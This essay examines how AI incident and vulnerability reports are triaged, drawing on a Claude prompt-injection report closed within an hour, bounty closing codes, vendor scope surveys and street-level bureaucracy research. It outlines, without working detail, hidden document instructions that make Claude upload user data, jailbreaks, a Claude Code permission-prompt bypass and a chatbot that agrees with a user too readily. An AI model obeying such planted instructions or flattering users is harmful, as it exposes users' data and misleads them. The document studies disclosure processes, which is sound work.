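# Frontline discretion and default rejection in the intake of AI incident and vulnerability reports

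## What happens to a report about an AI system after it is sent?

AI incident and vulnerability reporting means telling someone who can act that an AI system has failed, or could fail, in a harmful way. The reporter may be a security researcher, a customer or a journalist. The recipient may be the company that built the system, a platform that handles reports on the company's behalf, a public database or a government office. Intake is the receipt and first sorting of these reports, up to the first decision. Triage, the central part of intake, is judging whether a report is valid, how urgent it is and who should handle it.

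Triage staff work from written rules, which usually include a scope list, the programme's published list of the kinds of report it accepts and refuses. These rules leave gaps, and frontline discretion is the freedom of staff who handle individual cases to decide how a general rule applies. The political scientist Michael Lipsky coined the term "street-level bureaucracy" for public services whose frontline staff in effect make policy through their case decisions. Researchers on the subject have mostly studied caseworkers and inspectors. Few have published direct observations of AI triage staff, so the evidence about AI reports comes largely from programme policies, platform manuals and accounts by researchers who submitted reports.

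### A report that closed within an hour

Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes what happened when a security researcher reported a way to steal data from users of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. A document with hidden instructions could make Claude upload a user's private data to an attacker's account. The researcher reported this on 25 October 2025 through HackerOne, a company that runs reporting programmes for other firms. The ticket was closed an hour later. According to the reply, the issue was "explicitly out of scope" because it was a matter of model safety. The researcher publicly disagreed, and added an update on 30 October saying Anthropic had confirmed that flaws of this kind were in scope and that the ticket should not have been closed. The researcher attributed the closure to a "process hiccup".

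The researcher does not say who closed the ticket, and there are several possibilities. HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works* now describes a paid triage service in which an AI agent reviews each new report, typically within 5 to 15 minutes. The agent can send the report straight to HackerOne's validation team or queue it for a human intake analyst, who closes or forwards it. The agent can also close the report itself if it has enough information and confidence. HackerOne's manual does not name the service's buyers, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether the agent reviews reports to a given AI company.

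A report that survives this stage goes to an analyst who checks it, writes up the steps to reproduce the problem, suggests a severity score and a payment, and hands it to the company. The company's engineers then review it again. GitLab, a software firm and not an AI lab, instructs its engineers in *HackerOne Process* to "trust but verify" the platform's work and to determine whether the report is out of scope, an intended feature, informative or a duplicate. In HackerOne's *The View from the Other Side*, an analyst at the company warns reporters that a report can still be closed after the platform has passed it. Because every reviewer has to pass the report on, any one of them can end it.

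### Flaw, hazard, incident, vulnerability

The outcome of the Claude ticket depended on a label, and the field's labels overlap. The broadest is *flaw*, which means any condition or behaviour of an AI system that can violate a stated or implied safety, security or use policy. A pharmacy chatbot that reads body weights in pounds as if they were kilograms has a flaw, even if nobody has yet asked it for a dose. A *hazard* is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, such as the same chatbot being open to parents who want to know how much medicine to give a child. An *incident* is a real event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has occurred, such as a child falling ill after a parent follows the chatbot's answer. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an adversary could exploit, such as the one that let hidden instructions make Claude give up a user's files.

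These definitions follow *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) except in how they separate hazards from vulnerabilities. *FLARE-AI* defines both in the same words and separates them by profession, with safety engineers using the first term and security professionals the second. The definitions here separate them by whether there is an adversary, which is more useful to someone at an intake desk but doesn't settle every case. The Claude attack needed both a model that obeys a stranger's text, which sounds like a safety problem, and a network setting that let files out, which sounds like a security problem. Embrace The Red protested, "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries," and by that test the report had gone to the right desk.

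### Who makes the first decision

Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders for security flaws, and vulnerability disclosure programmes take similar reports, usually without paying. The platform's triagers or the company's engineers make the first decision on a report. The platform Bugcrowd assigns an application security engineer to review each new submission. Intigriti's triage team for managed programmes can close a report at its first review, according to the platform's *Submission states & close reasons*. Google handles reports in house. A security engineer assesses the report, and if the engineer files a bug with the product team, a panel votes on it, according to Google's *Frequently asked questions*.

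In March 2026, OpenAI opened a second bounty programme for abuse and safety risks that do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). Its safety and security bounty teams triage the submissions and may reroute them between the two programmes. In principle, this addresses what happened to the Claude ticket, because a report sent to the wrong programme can be moved instead of closed.

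Most of these programmes turn away complaints about what a model says. In its bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), harmful content and hallucinations, and asks people to email such reports to a model-safety address. Its list of voluntary commitments gives a different address for safety issues and jailbreaks. Google asks people to report jailbreaks and alignment issues through the feedback button in its products, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Anthropic made an exception in 2024, when it offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for jailbreaks that work across many topics, according to HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. But someone who reports a model-safety problem without an invitation gets less procedure than someone who reports a security bug. Anthropic promises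 bounty researchers an acknowledgement within three business days, but its policy includes no such promise for reports sent to the model-safety address.

Many people never find these addresses. Longpre and colleagues met many AI researchers who were unaware of OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting routes, and ordinary users seem even more likely than researchers to write to customer support instead. There, a support agent or sorting software presumably handles the message first, following a script for billing and login problems. This is a guess based on how support desks usually run, not on evidence from any AI company.

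Editors of an incident database such as the AI Incident Database, which gathers events from news coverage, instead decide whether an event belongs in the record, and their decision doesn't require anyone to fix anything. Software does some of this work too. The AI incidents monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, labels news items as incidents or hazards. One OECD entry, *Claude Code AI Sandbox Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Developer Data* (2026), has a summary tagged "AI generated".

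Government and coordination bodies are the remaining channel. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University helps researchers and vendors manage vulnerability disclosure. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) takes incident reports from organisations, especially those that run government systems and critical infrastructure. Longpre and colleagues describe both bodies' forms but not the staff who read them.

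### What twelve reporting systems accept

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems before designing a common form, consulting most of the forms between July 2025 and January 2026. The four company forms (two of them OpenAI's) accept reports only about that company's products, while the other eight accept reports about any system. Four of the twelve accept only vulnerabilities (Anthropic's, Google's, OpenAI's security form and CERT's). Only three accept hazards, vulnerabilities and every kind of incident without further limits, and all three belong to bodies that record AI failures but cannot repair them. One of these, the OECD's, is a reporting framework that some governments use internally and is not yet a public form. Someone who reported the pharmacy chatbot before anyone fell ill would have a hard time finding a recipient who could do something about it.

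| Feature | Finding across the 12 systems |
|---|---|
| Total fields | 7 (OpenAI's security form) to 53 (MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI) |
| Required fields | 4 (OpenAI's security form) to as many as 20 (CISA) |
| Allow anonymous reports | 3 |
| Have a route to public disclosure | 9 |
| Coordinate with other organisations | 8 |

A short form makes people more willing to report but leaves the triager to guess more of the details. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and where the user was, yet most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. Only CERT and Google ask whether the reporter has already made the problem public or is about to, although recipients called this information critical for setting priorities.

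The counts cover only formal arrangements. Nine systems have a route to public disclosure, for instance, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers make reports public or share them with competitors. The list is also partly out of date. Anthropic (2026) stopped taking new reports through its separate disclosure programme on 7 May 2026 and now directs reporters to its bug bounty, and OpenAI opened its safety bounty after the survey.

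### What the closing codes mean

When a report closes, someone (or the AI agent) records a closing code. HackerOne's codes matter to reporters beyond the single case, because the platform keeps a public reputation score for each of them. HackerOne's *Report States* sets out the effects:

| Closing code | Meaning | Change in reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The flaw was real and the company has fixed it | +7 |
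| Informative | The information is valid but calls for no action | 0 |
| Duplicate | Someone reported the issue earlier, or the company already knew | +2, 0 or −5, depending on the fate of the original |
| Not applicable | The report contains no valid, reproducible issue | −5 |
| Spam | The report describes no legitimate vulnerability, or is incomprehensible or abusive | −10 |

Losing reputation points may hurt a reporter's later submissions. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, paired HackerOne reports that had similar content but different outcomes, and found that reporters with higher reputations tended to do better in borderline cases. The comparison cannot rule out that these reporters also wrote better reports, but a newcomer with an unusual finding has some reason to worry about losing five points.

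"Informative" is the hardest code to interpret. HackerOne's staff and customers use it for out-of-scope reports, known issues and risks that the company has chosen to accept. Zheng and colleagues sorted the reasons for rejecting one common class of report and found twelve under this code, from bugs that nobody could reproduce to valid findings of low impact. Bugcrowd's guide for companies, *Assigning Submission Statuses*, lists reports with the equivalent code, "informational", as accepted, while its guide for researchers lists them as rejected. Google also uses "Won't fix" for several reasons, including that the product works as intended, the impact is too small, or staff had already found the issue. Bugcrowd and Intigriti do keep a separate code for "out of scope", and Bugcrowd has another for "not reproducible".

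This vagueness makes failures that fit no category harder to find. The same code can apply to a report that an expert examined and found harmless and to one that nobody knew where to put. Anyone who later searches the closed files for missed failures will not be able to tell them apart by code.

### Right and wrong closures

A *wrong closure* (a false negative) is the closing of a report about a real and important failure. The Claude ticket was one, according to Anthropic's own later account. A *wrong escalation* (a false positive) occurs when a triager passes on a report that turns out to describe nothing that needs fixing, which can waste an engineer's afternoon.

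Those two terms describe outcomes. *Default rejection* describes a process in which a report closes unless someone makes a positive case for keeping it open. HackerOne documents a small example. If a triager asks the reporter for more information and the report stays in that state for more than 30 days, it automatically closes as informative. The reporter loses no points, and nobody has to conclude that the flaw isn't real. *Defensive closure* describes a motive. Someone closes a report because closing is safer for them, not because the evidence favours it. Closing codes don't record this motive, and nothing in the public account of the Claude ticket points to it. A hurried reader with an ambiguous scope list would have produced the same result.

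Many closures are correct. Aonan Guan, a security researcher, reported a way around the restrictions on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the company marked the report as a duplicate, according to the trade news site SecurityWeek. If Anthropic already had the flaw on file, as that label implies, the closure was justified even though the flaw was real, because a second ticket would have added nothing to the repair.

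A closure is justified when it rests on a finding that the report is false, is already known, or is being handled by someone with the means to deal with it. Default rejection requires no finding, and in a defensive closure the person deciding acts to protect themselves instead of relying on one. Either can reach the right answer by luck. A rule that closes every report after 30 days of silence will remove many worthless reports, but it will also remove the occasional report of a serious failure.

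### Staff numbers and closure rates

The frequency of each kind of closure is much harder to establish. In the manuals cited above, HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Google describe the roles of their triage staff but don't say how many staff they have, how many reports each person handles, or what share of reports close at first reading. Google gives a volume of about 200 reports a week in an undated answer to reporters.

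Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) used Google's internal data in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* and state that most reports lead to no product bug. Their main dataset holds 957 distinct vulnerabilities from two years of submissions to the Google and Alphabet Vulnerability Rewards Program, one of Google's several bounty programmes, and its cloud offshoot. At 200 a week, two years would bring about 20,000 reports. Dividing 957 by 20,000 would not give a reliable acceptance rate, because the weekly figure may cover other programmes and other years, and the 957 excludes duplicates and bugs that reviewers did not class as vulnerabilities. The gap between the two numbers is consistent with a high closure rate, but it does not measure that rate or show how many closures were wrong.

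Zheng and colleagues collected 9,942 reports from HackerOne, 1,400 of which (14%) had not been accepted. The sample contains only reports that later became public, and rejected reports are less likely to become public, so the 14% is not a closure rate. These figures also do not isolate reports about AI. The HackerOne sample covers web, mobile, cloud and device software, and the main period that Wang and colleagues studied ended in December 2024, before Google added AI products to its abuse bounty programme.

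## How do caseworkers and inspectors decide ambiguous cases?

Researchers have spent decades watching and interviewing welfare caseworkers, police officers and inspectors. Their work is the nearest evidence of how a company's triagers decide ambiguous reports, which a closure rate would not show even if the company published it. Many of these researchers start from Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), which argues that frontline workers sort people into types because the job gives them little chance to do anything else.

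### Why staff sort people by type

Lipsky argues that frontline staff have too many cases and too little time. One observer found a court that handled 72 percent of its cases in a minute or less. Lipsky thinks hiring more people seldom solves the problem, because a free service has no price to hold demand down, so people ask for more of it as soon as it becomes easier to get. He compares this to the Long Island Expressway, where every added lane drew more drivers until the road was as slow as before. After New York introduced its 911 emergency number, so many people called that the city at one point ran a campaign asking them to call less.

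Adding staff also increases the attention each case gets by less than one might expect. If a school with 300 pupils in classes of 30 hires another teacher, the average class size falls to 27, and a teacher with 27 pupils works much as before. Social workers informally divide their files into active and inactive ones. A new colleague takes over some of the inactive files, so more clients get help, but the average client gets no more time.

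Recorded demand also depends on what an agency is set up to receive. In one year Boston's schools put 4,000 pupils in classes for children then labelled retarded and classified only 70 as emotionally disturbed, although specialists thought the two conditions about equally common. Lipsky attributes the difference to the city having special classes only for the first group. An AI company's count of reports by category could mislead in the same way if reporters have to choose from the categories on its form.

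Vague goals make the shortage worse. Legislators who cannot agree on what a programme is for often leave the conflict to the agency, which leaves it to the staff. Police officers, for example, may have to decide whether to keep order or enforce the law. Without a settled goal nobody can measure good work, and managers under budget pressure tend to favour the number of cases over the care given to each. A triage desk has the same difficulty because it exists both to catch dangerous failures and to spare engineers worthless reports. Counting the tickets closed per day does not measure whether the desk catches dangerous failures.

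Staff and managers respond by rationing, which often means making a service harder to ask for without openly refusing it. Lipsky's chapter on limiting access, *Rationing Services*, gives the example of an agency that takes complaints only in writing. It loses some frivolous complaints, but also some serious ones from people who would have telephoned. Housing inspectors in Boston could drop a case after three failed visits, and some became adept at ringing when the tenant who had complained was likely to be out. In 1976, New York's welfare offices were ending 18,000 cases a month. Half of the people they removed had missed an appointment, left a mailed questionnaire unanswered or failed to verify school attendance.

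In such cases nobody had to determine that the housing was sound or that the family did not need the money. This is default rejection, and HackerOne's 30-day rule works the same way. Lipsky assumes that managers usually know what such rules do. He cites a 1969 document in which New York's Budget Bureau expected inconvenience to deter people who were barely eligible for welfare. One document is weak evidence about managers in general, but it shows that an agency can intend this effect.

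Two further habits save time by letting someone else decide. In *screening*, a receptionist or clerk exercises discretion in place of the official who formally decides. In *rubber-stamping*, the official adopts another person's judgment instead of making their own. A bug bounty platform screens reports for its client companies, and an engineer who accepts the platform's severity score without checking it is rubber-stamping. GitLab's "trust but verify" instruction guards against this.

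Over time these habits shape how staff think. In his chapter on the "client-processing mentality", Lipsky argues that workers' attitudes come largely from the job and much less from their upbringing. They rely on mental shortcuts to simplify a complicated reality, and some of these harden into stereotypes. They also narrow their idea of the job to something they can manage. A police officer who thinks of the work as keeping the peace can ignore a minor offence without feeling negligent. Some workers deny having any discretion, saying things like "It's the law." A triager can say "out of scope" in the same way when the scope list supports either reading.

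Lipsky argues that once staff depend on a routine, "anomalous information is not heard" because it threatens the assumptions that make the work bearable. This is his most worrying claim for failures nobody has named yet. Staff defend the routine with remembered cases ("I once had a client who ..."). A triager who has closed fifty reports of a chatbot inventing private details about strangers might close a similar report in which the details are real and come from another customer's files. Lipsky makes a good case that people under pressure will miss such things, but he does not measure how often they do.

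His account also has a gap concerning senior managers. *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Management and the Corrupted World of Service* draws on a qualitative study to argue that they too have considerable discretion, and that how they use it can add to the confused policies and resource shortages that frontline staff face. The same could be true at AI companies, where a triager may have no say over the scope list or the staffing budget.

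### How to prove, how to interpret, what to do

Lipsky explains the pressure on officials better than he explains their doubts. To find out what officials are unsure about in hard cases, the Dutch public administration researcher Nadine Raaphorst interviewed 17 tax officials who audit small and medium-sized businesses (*How to prove, how to interpret and what to do?*, 2017). Under a policy of trust towards taxpayers, these officials judge whether a tax return is acceptable rather than whether every figure is right. Most of them wanted to know what she meant by "uncertainty", but they told long stories when she asked about difficult or complicated situations. She analysed 37 of these stories.

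Only four stories were about proof. In one, an official felt sure that the owner of a hospitality business was hiding income. The hard part was convincing others, so the official traced how an order moved from the customer to the till, compared the profits of similar businesses and planned to question third parties. The official wanted a calculation that the owner would understand and a judge would accept.

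An AI report can put a triager in the same position. Suppose a parent sends one screenshot of a pharmacy chatbot recommending a dangerous dose. The triager finds the screenshot believable, but asks the chatbot the same question ten times and gets only safe answers. To persuade an engineer, the triager needs to know what was different about the parent's conversation, and the parent may not know either.

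Twelve stories were about problems of interpretation that more facts would not have solved. In eight of these the rules conflicted with the official's sympathy or sense of justice, and in four the rules themselves were vague. One official found an employment agency registered in the wrong sector, which saved it about €120,000 a year. He believed that applying the correction to four years would bankrupt a business where 500 people worked. The minister's slogan was "good is good enough", and the official asked, "But what is good enough?" He would have preferred a number. He talked such cases over with two or three colleagues, but still wondered why he corrected one firm and let another go.

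The Claude ticket was an interpretation problem too. Another screenshot would not have settled whether it was a matter of safety or of security.

The remaining 21 stories were about action. Officials had lost control of a situation, or feared they would, and often had to improvise. One official telephoned a business owner from a room where nine colleagues were listening, and the owner began to rant. The official moved to another room, let the man vent and tried to get his email address, because the man could not "flee" once the official had it. Other stories involved negotiations that went badly, or bookkeeping so chaotic that the usual method of inspection failed.

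A triager could face a similar situation. A reporter might write in the evening that an AI agent is cancelling patients' appointments at a clinic, that nobody there is answering the phone, and that the details will go online at midnight. Reproducing the fault, scoring it and handing it over, as is usual, could take days, so the triager would have to decide whom to wake before knowing whether the report is true.

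These counts show which difficulties officials chose to talk about, not how often each occurs or what the officials did at the time. Raaphorst also warns that the officials she studied had unusual freedom and an unusual amount of information about the people they inspected. She expects staff with less of both, and with endless demand, to experience uncertainty differently. Many triage desks probably fit that description better than a tax office does.

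### Whether the same evidence counts for less from some people

Officials who cannot be sure of the facts may look at the person instead. The sociological theory of *double standards* holds that a person's status changes how an evaluator reads other evidence about them. For example, an employer looks for hidden problems in an outstanding CV from a mother of three but accepts the same CV from a father of three. The theory also holds that evaluators need less evidence to conclude that someone is incompetent if that person has low status.

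*Do tax officials use double standards in evaluating citizen-clients?* (Raaphorst, Groeneveld and Van de Walle, 2018) tested this with a policy-capturing study, in which people judge many invented cases so that researchers can work out what drives their judgments. The cases described business owners and varied the quality of their bookkeeping (three levels), their conduct (avoiding contact, talking around questions or answering to the point), their apparent education (lower or higher) and the street where photographs placed the business (poorer or wealthier), which made 36 combinations. Each official judged all 36, plus four repeats to check consistency. The researchers kept the 23 officials whose answers were consistent, which gave 828 judgments. Officials rated on a seven-point scale whether things seemed fine, whether they trusted the owner and whether they would look more critically.

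The evidence affected the "seems fine" rating far more than the person did. Orderly invoices raised the rating by about 2.1 points compared with hardly any records, and answering to the point raised it by about 0.8 compared with avoiding contact. Neither education nor the street had a significant effect of its own.

The researchers then checked whether an owner's status changed how officials read the other signals. They found one such effect, significant only at the looser 10 percent level. Officials were slightly harder on less educated owners who talked around a question, and slightly easier on those who avoided contact. One official explained the leniency by suggesting that a less educated owner who avoids contact may just be insecure, while a more educated one looks suspicious.

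Raaphorst and colleagues treat this as evidence that officials sometimes use double standards, but the evidence is weak. They tested 24 such combinations, and at the 10 percent level chance alone would produce two or three statistically significant results on average. Adding all the combinations to the statistical model did not significantly improve its fit. But the study may have missed a real effect, because the sample was small, the scenarios stated the owner's education outright, and some officials said they had tried to ignore both this and the photographs. Raaphorst and colleagues also cite an experiment by Schram and colleagues (2009) in which welfare case managers were more likely to punish black clients than white clients for breaking rules.

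The tax study is mildly reassuring for unknown reporters of AI failures, since clear steps that reproduce the fault should count for much more than a missing reputation. But someone reporting a new kind of failure often can't supply clear steps, and Zheng and colleagues found in their study of HackerOne reports that reputation was associated with better outcomes in borderline cases. One explanation would be a double standard, in which triagers read a terse, incomplete report as an expert's shorthand or a beginner's confusion depending on the reporter's reputation score. The reverse is also possible, since an expert who leaves out a demonstration may seem to be hiding a weak finding. Researchers could test this by giving triagers identical reports with different reputation scores.

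### Workers who bend rules, and agencies that learn

Discretion can lead to unfairness, but it also lets sensible workers get round a bad rule. Steven Maynard-Moody and Michael Musheno collected stories from police officers, teachers and counsellors for *Cops, Teachers, Counselors* (2003). These workers often described themselves as acting for the people in front of them, and some bent rules or went to great trouble for someone they thought deserved it. This sometimes meant protecting clients from the agency, whereas Lipsky describes staff who mostly protect themselves from clients.

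A triager of this kind would spend an extra hour on a puzzling report that the scope list excludes, or take it to another team. Handling novel failures requires such people. But workers choose whom to help, and according to Raaphorst and colleagues, Maynard-Moody and Musheno found that workers respond better to cooperative people than to manipulative or over-demanding ones. Someone who has found a dangerous failure and can't get an answer is likely to become demanding.

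Two researchers think discretion can also benefit the agency. The economist Michael Piore, in *Sociology, Street-Level Bureaucracy, and the Management of the Public Sector* (2011), presents street-level bureaucracy as an answer to the complaint that government rules are rigid. Roberto Pires, who studied labour inspectors in Brazil, similarly argued that agencies can learn from inspectors' discretion. An inspector who adapts a rule to an unusual workplace learns something that the people who wrote the rule did not know. If inspectors compare such cases and managers listen, the agency can change the rule.

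Comparing cases is essential because colleagues can't learn from an exception that one person keeps to themselves. Some workers do this without being told to, like the tax officials who took vague cases to their colleagues. Zacka (2017), in *When the State Meets the Street*, likewise links situations that the rules don't settle to informal categories and to workers' accountability to their peers. Petersen (2021), in *Discretion and Public Digitalisation*, spent three years with staff in two Danish municipalities during a national push to automate casework. She found that staff exercised discretion by collaborating and negotiating, and that discretion affected what they recorded as well as what they decided.

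Colleagues can also encourage or discourage an unusual decision. *From Poker Games to Kitchen Tables* (Raaphorst and Loyens, 2018) reviews earlier research and reports that inspectors who share discretion in a team can do more, because each can draw on the others' authority and skills. It also reports that officials avoid decisions they expect another unit to overturn. A platform analyst who has seen a company reject several odd reports might therefore stop sending them, and the company's engineers would not learn about the problems those reports describe.

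### How well the comparison fits AI triage

Lipsky (1969), in *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy*, defined a street-level bureaucrat as a public employee who deals constantly with citizens, works fairly independently and can greatly affect their lives. He expected his conclusions to hold when resources are inadequate, staff face threats or challenges to their authority, and people expect contradictory things of them. Triagers at OpenAI or HackerOne are not public employees, and most presumably never meet a reporter or feel physically threatened by one.

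Other conditions do match. Google receives about 200 reports a week, which suggests a substantial caseload. Scope lists leave room for interpretation, as the Claude ticket showed. Supervision is probably weak for individual rejections, where it matters most. The next reviewer reads any report that passes, but a closed report gets a second reading only if someone asks for one. Triagers may also close reports for fear of blame, a separate motive from overwork.

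Triagers work in writing, so they can usually put a difficult message aside for an hour and ask a colleague. The official with the ranting business owner could not do this until he had an email address. Of Raaphorst's 37 stories, 13 concerned negotiations or someone's emotions or private life, and such difficulties should be rarer in a ticket queue. Triagers may also feel less sympathy. The tax officials who agonised over a correction had usually met the person who would pay for it, and a triager who sees only a username has less reason to bend a rule.

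Lipsky's public agencies had to avoid seeming to ration a vital service, and New York's planners rejected some deterrents partly because welfare applicants had a legal right to an answer within a month. A private company can publish a list of what it refuses to read, close a programme when it likes, and hire more triagers without asking taxpayers. Lipsky's point about demand may apply more strongly to bug bounties than to welfare offices, because a bounty pays people to send reports. Faster answers and higher rewards would attract more reports, so extra triagers might not mean more time for each one.

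Reporters also differ from welfare clients because they offer information that may protect other people, rather than asking for help. Wrongly closing a report can therefore harm users who had no part in it and may never hear of it. Lipsky argued that an overloaded agency loses nothing when clients give up, because others take their place. An AI company loses useful information when a good reporter gives up, though its staff may not notice.

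Lipsky's theory probably describes the treatment of ordinary users better than that of established security researchers. His clients had little power over the staff who judged them. Some reporters know more about the failure than the person reading their report, and they can publish their findings, as the researcher behind the Claude report did. A parent who writes to customer support about a chatbot's advice has neither the expertise nor the audience, and is much closer to Lipsky's clients.

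Findings that depend only on volume and unclear rules are the most likely to carry over to AI incident and vulnerability reporting. Triagers with a long queue will sort by familiar type, and automatic closing rules will remove some good reports along with bad ones. Problems of proof and interpretation should also appear, since they don't require a face-to-face meeting. It is much less certain that triagers apply double standards, privately redefine their job, or bend rules for reporters they like. These habits depend on what staff can see of a person and how their employer judges their work, and both vary between intake desks.

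The cause behind Lipsky's claim about anomalies, the need to get through the work, is surely present in AI triage, but nobody has shown that the effect follows. The claim should be easier to test there than it was for Lipsky, because a triager who closes an odd report usually leaves the reporter's own words on file, while a police officer who walks past something odd may leave no trace.

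## Which AI failures fall outside the categories, and what happened to reports of them?

A triager who opens an odd report can check whether the scope list excludes the failure instead of asking whether it is dangerous. The triager can reject the report just by citing a line of the list, which takes a minute and is usually the safer choice for them. Accepting it requires them to reproduce the failure, judge how much harm it could do and convince an engineer that it deserves attention.

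### How a scope list makes refusal easy

The bounty policy that Anthropic published in May 2026 covers vulnerabilities in "infrastructure and code" and excludes issues related to "model content and responses". Nearly every chatbot failure involves a response, so a triager could describe the attack in the Claude ticket as data theft, which the policy covers, or as a model responding badly to a text, which it excludes. The policy does not mention prompt injection, the term security researchers use for an attack through hidden instructions.

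Both descriptions are accurate, since "data theft" describes the result of the failure and "bad response" describes the mechanism. Scope lists usually contain entries of both kinds, so one report can match both an in-scope entry and an out-of-scope entry. The list doesn't specify which entry takes precedence, and a hurried triager can stop at the first match.

### What 264 vendors accept

The choice of description matters at many companies besides Anthropic. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI vendors handle vulnerability reports. They took the vendors from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm, and used bounty platforms, search engines and the vendors' websites to look for a way to report a flaw. They found none for 96 vendors (36%). Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies.

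The companies that build the underlying models did better. Of these, 8% had no channel and 48% mentioned AI. Among data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no channel. The sample also leaves out businesses that only put someone else's chatbot on their website, so it would not include the pharmacy with the dosing chatbot.

Where a policy did mention AI failures, Piao and colleagues recorded whether it accepted or refused each type:

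| Failure named in the policy | Policies accepting it | Policies taking a position | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 14 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 22 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 11 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 7 | 14% |

These percentages are easy to misread. Ten policies accept harmful output, which is 45% of the 22 that take a position on it but less than 4% of the 264 vendors. The numbers are also small enough that one more company accepting hallucination reports would double that figure. (Piao and colleagues give 17% for hallucination in their introduction, but their own counts come to one in seven.)

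Failures that a policy defines by their result, such as access to someone else's data or an action the user never authorised, were in scope 91% of the time. A reporter who finds a prompt injection that leaks files is therefore better off calling it a data leak. Professional bug hunters probably know this, but an ordinary user who writes that "the AI did something weird with my document" does not, and may have a valid report rejected because of its wording.

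Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles. They call 46 vendors (17%) proactive because they clarify how to report AI failures. Another 115 (44%) are silent, because they have a reporting channel but haven't updated its policy for AI. The remaining 103 (39%) are restrictive. Most of these have no channel, and only seven run a programme that refuses AI reports outright.

"Proactive" is a generous label for the 46 vendors. Eight of them, including OpenAI at the time, excluded AI problems from their reward programmes and offered an unpaid form or email address instead. Another 29 covered AI under their ordinary security policy, mostly by listing products or attack types, and five of these accepted only well-known attacks. A report of a failure nobody has named would have the best chance with the other nine, which Piao and colleagues call active supporters. Four of those invite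 unfamiliar kinds of report. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, states that its categories "are not exhaustive". Anthropic is also one of the nine, so even companies in this group can close good reports.

A policy that does not mention AI vulnerabilities is harder to interpret than one that excludes them. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, does not mention them in its policy, yet it has fixed a prompt injection flaw. Another 49 vendors whose policies omit AI vulnerabilities use bounty platforms with AI categories on their forms, so a reporter can select "prompt injection" with no assurance that the vendor wants such reports.

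### How the policies compare with real incidents

Piao and colleagues used the AI Incident Database to check whether vendors ask for reports of the failures that hurt people. Of 1,130 incidents recorded up to the end of 2024, they linked 320 to companies in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of these and misinformation 15%, for a total of 41%, but only 5% of the vendors accept reports of these content problems as vulnerabilities. Some vendors, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, gave a lot of attention to model theft and to inputs designed to fool models, each of which accounted for less than a tenth of the incidents.

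The mismatch is real but probably smaller than those figures suggest. The database relies heavily on news coverage, and journalists are more likely to notice a chatbot spreading falsehoods than a security hole that a company quietly repairs. The 5% figure also counts a small start-up the same as OpenAI, which accounted for about a fifth of company mentions in the incidents. A vendor that refuses a content complaint in its bounty programme may still accept it through a feedback button, although outsiders cannot see what happens to it there.

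Policies can also take years to cover a known type of failure. The earliest mention of AI that Piao and colleagues found was an exclusion, by the travel site Tripadvisor in December 2018. In 2016, researchers published the first attack that copies a model by querying it, but no vendor listed such attacks as eligible until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Companies may have accepted some of these reports earlier under general terms, but triagers would not have found the attack on a scope list.

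### Why vendors keep the scope narrow

Some vendors argue that a bounty programme is the wrong tool for failures without a discrete fix. A security ticket normally ends when an engineer changes the code, but no single change stops a model from inventing facts. OpenAI's policy, as Piao and colleagues quote it, excluded such problems because they "cannot be fixed directly" and need broader research. This is a good reason not to pay a bounty or assign the ticket to an engineer, but a much weaker reason to discard the information, because researchers working on the broader problem need examples of it. A scope list that only separates "accepted" from "refused" doesn't show which refused reports should be kept for research.

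Another difficulty is that anyone can reword a successful jailbreak, so a company that paid for each version could keep paying indefinitely. Google's policy describes full mitigation of jailbreaks as possibly "completely infeasible". More conventional flaws can raise a similar problem. In its May 2026 policy, Anthropic says it is working on a general fix for bypasses of the permission prompt in Claude Code, and will probably close new reports as duplicates if the fix will cover them. That is sensible as long as somebody checks that the fix will cover each report, because a bypass with a different cause could be mistaken for another variant and closed.

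Vendors most often gave the simpler reason that the reporter had not shown enough impact. Eight vendors cited this, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five said such failures were hard to reproduce, and four had decided to accept a low risk. Any of these can be true of a particular report, but a scope list applies them to a whole class of reports that nobody has read yet. The same line in the list excludes both a hallucinated restaurant review, which has little impact, and a hallucinated drug dose, which might kill someone.

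Five of the nine active supporters will consider an excluded type of failure if the reporter demonstrates harm, and four will if the reporter supplies a reproducible or otherwise strong demonstration. These exceptions help experts most, since a frightened user is unlikely to have a repeatable test.

Finally, many companies say that content problems belong in a separate channel. In explaining why it runs a dedicated programme for abuse risks, Google says they "are often inherent to product features". The strength of this argument depends on how well the separate channel works. Google's abuse programme pays rewards, but the eight vendors that excluded AI issues from their bounties offered none. Piao and colleagues could not tell which department receives messages sent to the safety addresses, and they suggest that future research look into this.

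### The gap between security and safety channels

A company with separate security and safety channels must divide reports between them. Security staff look for an adversary who gets past a protection, while safety staff look for content that the model should not produce. These criteria cover a stolen password and a recipe for poison, but they leave out at least two kinds of failure.

In one kind of failure, an adversary causes harm through the model's own behaviour. Security staff may see this as a misbehaving model and safety staff may see it as a data breach, so each group has reason to think the report belongs to the other. Rehberger's report about Claude described a failure of this kind.

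The other kind of failure involves no adversary and no single forbidden message. A chatbot may agree with a user a little too readily several hundred times, and the harm comes from the accumulation. Security staff have no breach to repair, and safety staff who check one message at a time may find nothing wrong. Allan Brooks reported a failure like this to OpenAI.

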